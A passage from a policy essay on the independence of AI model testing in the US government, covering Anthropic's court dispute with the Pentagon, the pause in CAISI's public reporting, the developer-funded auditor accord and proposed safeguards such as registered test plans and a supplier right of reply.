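Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The full court had apparently not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree, noting that it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive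 in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). For now, Anthropic has one judgment in its favour, which Axios expected the government to appeal, and one against it.

Each side has a serious argument. An elected government is accountable for how it uses force, and a commander can't stop mid-operation to check whether a supplier's policy allows the next step. A developer can also change a hosted model through an update, so a military that depends on one has grounds to worry if the supplier objects to some of its missions. But companies normally choose what they sell and on what terms, and if the Pentagon found Anthropic's limits unacceptable, it could have ended the contract and bought from a competitor. The label went further because it also restricted what defence contractors could use for Pentagon work. Lawyers at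 Blank Rome have since advised contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

Neither court had to decide how often Claude makes mistakes. A buyer can reject a supplier's terms and still test its model fairly, but it may be hard to persuade outsiders that the test was fair. If the Pentagon now published a study in which Claude made twice as many errors as Gemini, many readers would suspect retaliation. Others would suspect that a later study favouring Claude was part of a settlement, if the two sides reached one. The department could reduce these suspicions by removing the models' names before anyone marked the answers and by giving the work to an office with no role in the dispute.

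The effect on other suppliers may matter more. Tillipman observes that the government is the largest buyer, writes the rules and controls access to federal business, and that every other frontier developer saw the consequences Anthropic faced for defying it. A presidential memorandum issued in June also directs defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies that show a pattern of conduct inconsistent with its AI policies. A supplier worried about exclusion might agree more readily to government tests, which would produce more evidence. It might also be slower to report a failure voluntarily or to object to a badly designed test.

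### The pause in CAISI's reporting

CAISI, the American testing centre, was well placed to provide findings that didn't come from a buyer. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 model assessments, some before release. About a week after the June executive order on frontier models, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the centre to stop reporting publicly on its assessments while the government implemented the order. Tillipman notes that the testing continued.

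The restriction still seems to hold for American models. Since then, the centre has listed work on a Chinese model, and Scale AI has published their joint DualChem benchmark, but no new public assessment of an American model appears to have come out by early December. Members of Congress began asking why in August, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from 8 November carried by ABC News.

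Officials may have good reasons for some of this secrecy. A detailed account of how a model helps with cyberattacks could assist attackers, and developers may have shared unreleased models on condition of confidentiality. These reasons justify withholding prompts and attack methods, but they don't explain why the centre couldn't publish a short verdict or a date by which reporting will resume. The original explanation has also weakened, because the White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that in November the administration declined to give key documents about the framework to a non-profit that had sued for them, despite an agreement in September.

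A centre that publishes findings about foreign models but withholds those about domestic ones misleads readers even if every published finding is accurate. If an American centre tested ten American and ten Chinese models and found serious faults in three of each, the public would learn of three faulty Chinese models and no faulty American ones. An agency choosing between two American models would get no help unless the centre shared its results privately.

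Turnover in the centre's leadership adds to the uncertainty. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now fills in. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money, which it needs. Both could happen, because a larger budget would pay for more tests but wouldn't give the centre more freedom to publish the results.

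### Auditors hired by the developers

As public reporting narrowed, the White House turned to auditors that the developers would hire. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers: internal controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that oversees the rest. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

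On 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the month. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), they must also announce a timetable for technical safety controls by then and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. The board committees will "aim" to meet by the same January date to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors' own work has no deadline, so a committee could review compliance before it receives an audit.

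In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026), who runs the assessment firm Schellman, identifies a larger gap. The accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree a scope too narrow to cover the main risks. Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships, use defined criteria and submit to independent quality review. The gap is real, though her firm sells this kind of service and would gain from demanding standards.

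An audit can be sound even when the audited company pays for it. Public companies pay the firms that audit their accounts. After the Enron scandal, Congress made independent board committees responsible for hiring those firms, barred the firms from selling many other services to the same clients, and created a public board to inspect their work. The AI accord has a board committee, but its published terms contain nothing like the other two protections.

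The new auditors could still learn things that no public buyer can, such as how a developer monitors its models during training or whether staff fixed a problem that an earlier test had found. An inspector general can usually demand records from an agency but not from OpenAI. However, the auditors will report to a committee of the company's own board, and the published terms don't require the reports to be shown to agencies or the public. The audits also cover controls against dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so a benefits agency couldn't learn from a favourable audit whether a model omits a claimant's disability. Microsoft and Amazon, through which many public bodies get their models, are not among the six companies.

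Earlier pledges give some reason for caution. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, 2025) examined how companies had carried out a previous set and recommended changes to address vague commitments and limited public transparency. Both problems apply to the new accord. ABC News reports that the administration hasn't said how it will monitor the companies' compliance.

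### Testing the safeguards against these cases

A legal duty to publish would have made the CAISI pause much harder to impose, because officials would have needed Congress to change the law. The duty has to cover every completed test, or an agency could publish only the results it likes. It also needs a short exception, with an end date, for flaws that a supplier hasn't yet fixed. The main danger is that an agency required to publish its tests may stop testing. A requirement to test before large-scale use would prevent that.

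Protected funding would help bodies such as the Pentagon's independent testing office, which lost most of its staff on the defense secretary's order even though the law protects its director. Congress could reserve a fixed share of AI spending for evaluation. One percent of a $200 million contract, or $2 million, would pay for about 100 tests like the benefits agency's test of claim summaries. A fixed share would grow as the agency buys more AI, but it would also give the testers a small interest in larger purchases, so the money should go to a separate body rather than the team running the project.

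Fixed terms protect the person in charge. The head of the GAO serves a single 15-year term and only Congress can end it early, while Ontario's auditor general serves ten years and can't be reappointed. Neither has to please a government to keep the job. American inspectors general have no fixed term, and the 2025 dismissals showed how exposed they are. A fixed term would have given CAISI's directors more protection, but it wouldn't have stopped an order to withhold reports. A fixed term can also do harm, because it keeps a weak or partisan appointee in office for years.

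An agency registers a test plan by recording its cases, measures and pass mark with an outside body before it sees any results. This prevents the agency from fooling itself by picking out favourable results afterwards. If a tool makes no difference and the agency compares 20 independent measures at the usual 5% threshold, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference by luck, and could then report only that one. A registered plan would still have allowed Great Ormond Street to drop its unreliable scoring of letters, but readers would have seen what the researchers first meant to measure and why they stopped measuring it.

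Suppliers should also have a right of reply. A hospital may have switched off a feature by mistake or tested an old version, and the supplier is often the first to notice. Audit bodies already print the responses of the agencies they criticise, and Anthropic's complaint about missing notice shows why a company facing exclusion needs the same chance. The supplier could have 30 days to comment before the agency publishes the result and the reply together. The supplier shouldn't be able to veto the report or delay it by releasing an update. The agency can publish the result for the version it tested and add a second result if the update fixes the fault.
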